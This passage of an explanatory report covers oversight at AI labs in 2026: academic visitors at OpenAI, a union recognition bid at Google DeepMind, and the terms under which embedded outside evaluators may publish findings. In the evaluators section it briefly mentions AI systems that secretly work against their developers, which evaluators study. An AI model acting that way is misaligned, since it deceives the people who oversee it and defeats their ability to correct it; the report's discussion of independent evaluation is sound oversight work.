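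The professors' careers don't depend on OpenAI, so they are better placed than its employees to publish something the company dislikes. But OpenAI doesn't say in its public description whether it can delay or veto their papers, what data they may take away, or who settles a disagreement. The students look more exposed, because a doctoral candidate whose thesis relies on OpenAI's data could lose a year's work if the company withdrew the data. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by publishing the agreement its visitors sign.

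### The union bid at DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have tried to get a say through a union. In May 2026 two British unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representing about 1,000 employees, in what would be the first union at a frontier lab. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted backed the bid. The other staff had not voted, so the result is little guide to their views.

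The workers wanted Google to restore its promise not to build AI for weapons, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse to work on projects they considered immoral. UNESCO's standard for researchers already includes such a right to refuse. None of the workers' demands would give anyone a right to publish, so they are mainly about the freedom to choose work.

Within weeks, a Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company would not recognise the unions "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service (Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026)). A CWU official complained that Google had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both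 sides, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. Steinhorn reported at the start of December that staff expected to vote soon and that a simple majority of votes would be enough.

Even if a union won that ballot, its members might not get what they want. DeepMind's lawyers argue that the law entitles a recognised union to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, and they are right about the statutory minimum. The union could negotiate over anything else only if Google agreed. British law protects strikes only in disputes mainly about matters such as working conditions, discipline or the allocation of work. A strike to stop a Pentagon contract might not be protected, but a strike for the right to refuse certain tasks would be more likely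 to qualify.

Union recognition would still help. A union can pay for lawyers, advise a member before she speaks to a reporter, and make it harder for managers to dismiss a complaint as one person's eccentricity. Staff could challenge a contract clause together, so a junior researcher would not have to be the first to object. Researchers also have unusual power to disrupt the business. Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that models like Gemini need constant maintenance, so the companies "cannot afford strikes".

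Google agreed in November to let Prospect, another British union, recruit staff at its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### Can outside evaluators take the place of free employees?

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies offered a different remedy. They would embed outside evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but evaluators commonly saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

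An evaluator has some advantages over an employee. She is paid to look for faults, has no equity at stake if her firm is properly independent, and can't lose a promotion at the company she criticises. These advantages matter much less if that company controls what she publishes.

Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the companies' private talks told Reuters in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

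Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

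Companies have reason to fear for their trade secrets, as they do when researchers change employers. But a ban on working for two labs at once, or a waiting period before working for another, would protect those secrets better than a right to approve reports. Anthropic's rule for new firms is also backwards in one respect, because a new firm that hopes for more work has the most reason to please the company and so most needs protection from it.

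Financial ties raise a similar problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no pay that depends on their findings, and no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a large partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. That partnership is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business.

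Evaluators have produced useful reports even when companies could limit what they published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, the company approved which non-public facts could appear, and METR then wrote the public version. The public version included information that no outsider could have discovered alone, but it omitted the facts that companies had removed.

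The agreements that OpenAI signed in November are better than the October reports suggested. OpenAI chose four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. The terms for publication are close to the medical editors' rule. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

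The access is still limited. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single training run, though the run is OpenAI's largest of its type. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued these terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

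A company that chooses its evaluators can decline to invite them back. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would partly address this problem by licensing independent organisations to verify companies' safety claims. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) compared the idea to the rules for aircraft and new drugs, where the manufacturer doesn't have the final say. Licences would set a minimum standard of independence, but they would not by themselves stop companies from choosing the most lenient licensed evaluator.

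Even well-protected evaluators could tell the public only some of what employees could. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deals with AI systems that secretly work against their developers. Evaluators assigned to that problem will not report that a study of job losses has disappeared or that a sales team has agreed to a new military use. They also leave after a few months, while employees see how the company behaves when a failed test could delay a release.

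Evaluators also depend on those employees. Apollo is not allowed to publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm, which is a useful safeguard. But it works only if an employee speaks to Apollo first, and the dismissals of October 2026 may have made that less likely.
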